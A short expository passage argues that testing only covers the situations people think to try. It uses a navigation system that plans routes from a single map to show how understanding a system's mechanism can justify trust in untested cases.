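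Testing can answer these questions only for the situations we think of and are able to try. For the rest, we have to rely on what we know about the mechanism. If engineers know that a navigation system plans all its routes from one map, they can correct a street on that map and have good reason to trust routes that nobody has checked. They wouldn't have that reason if the system used a list of stored routes, even if it had passed the same tests.
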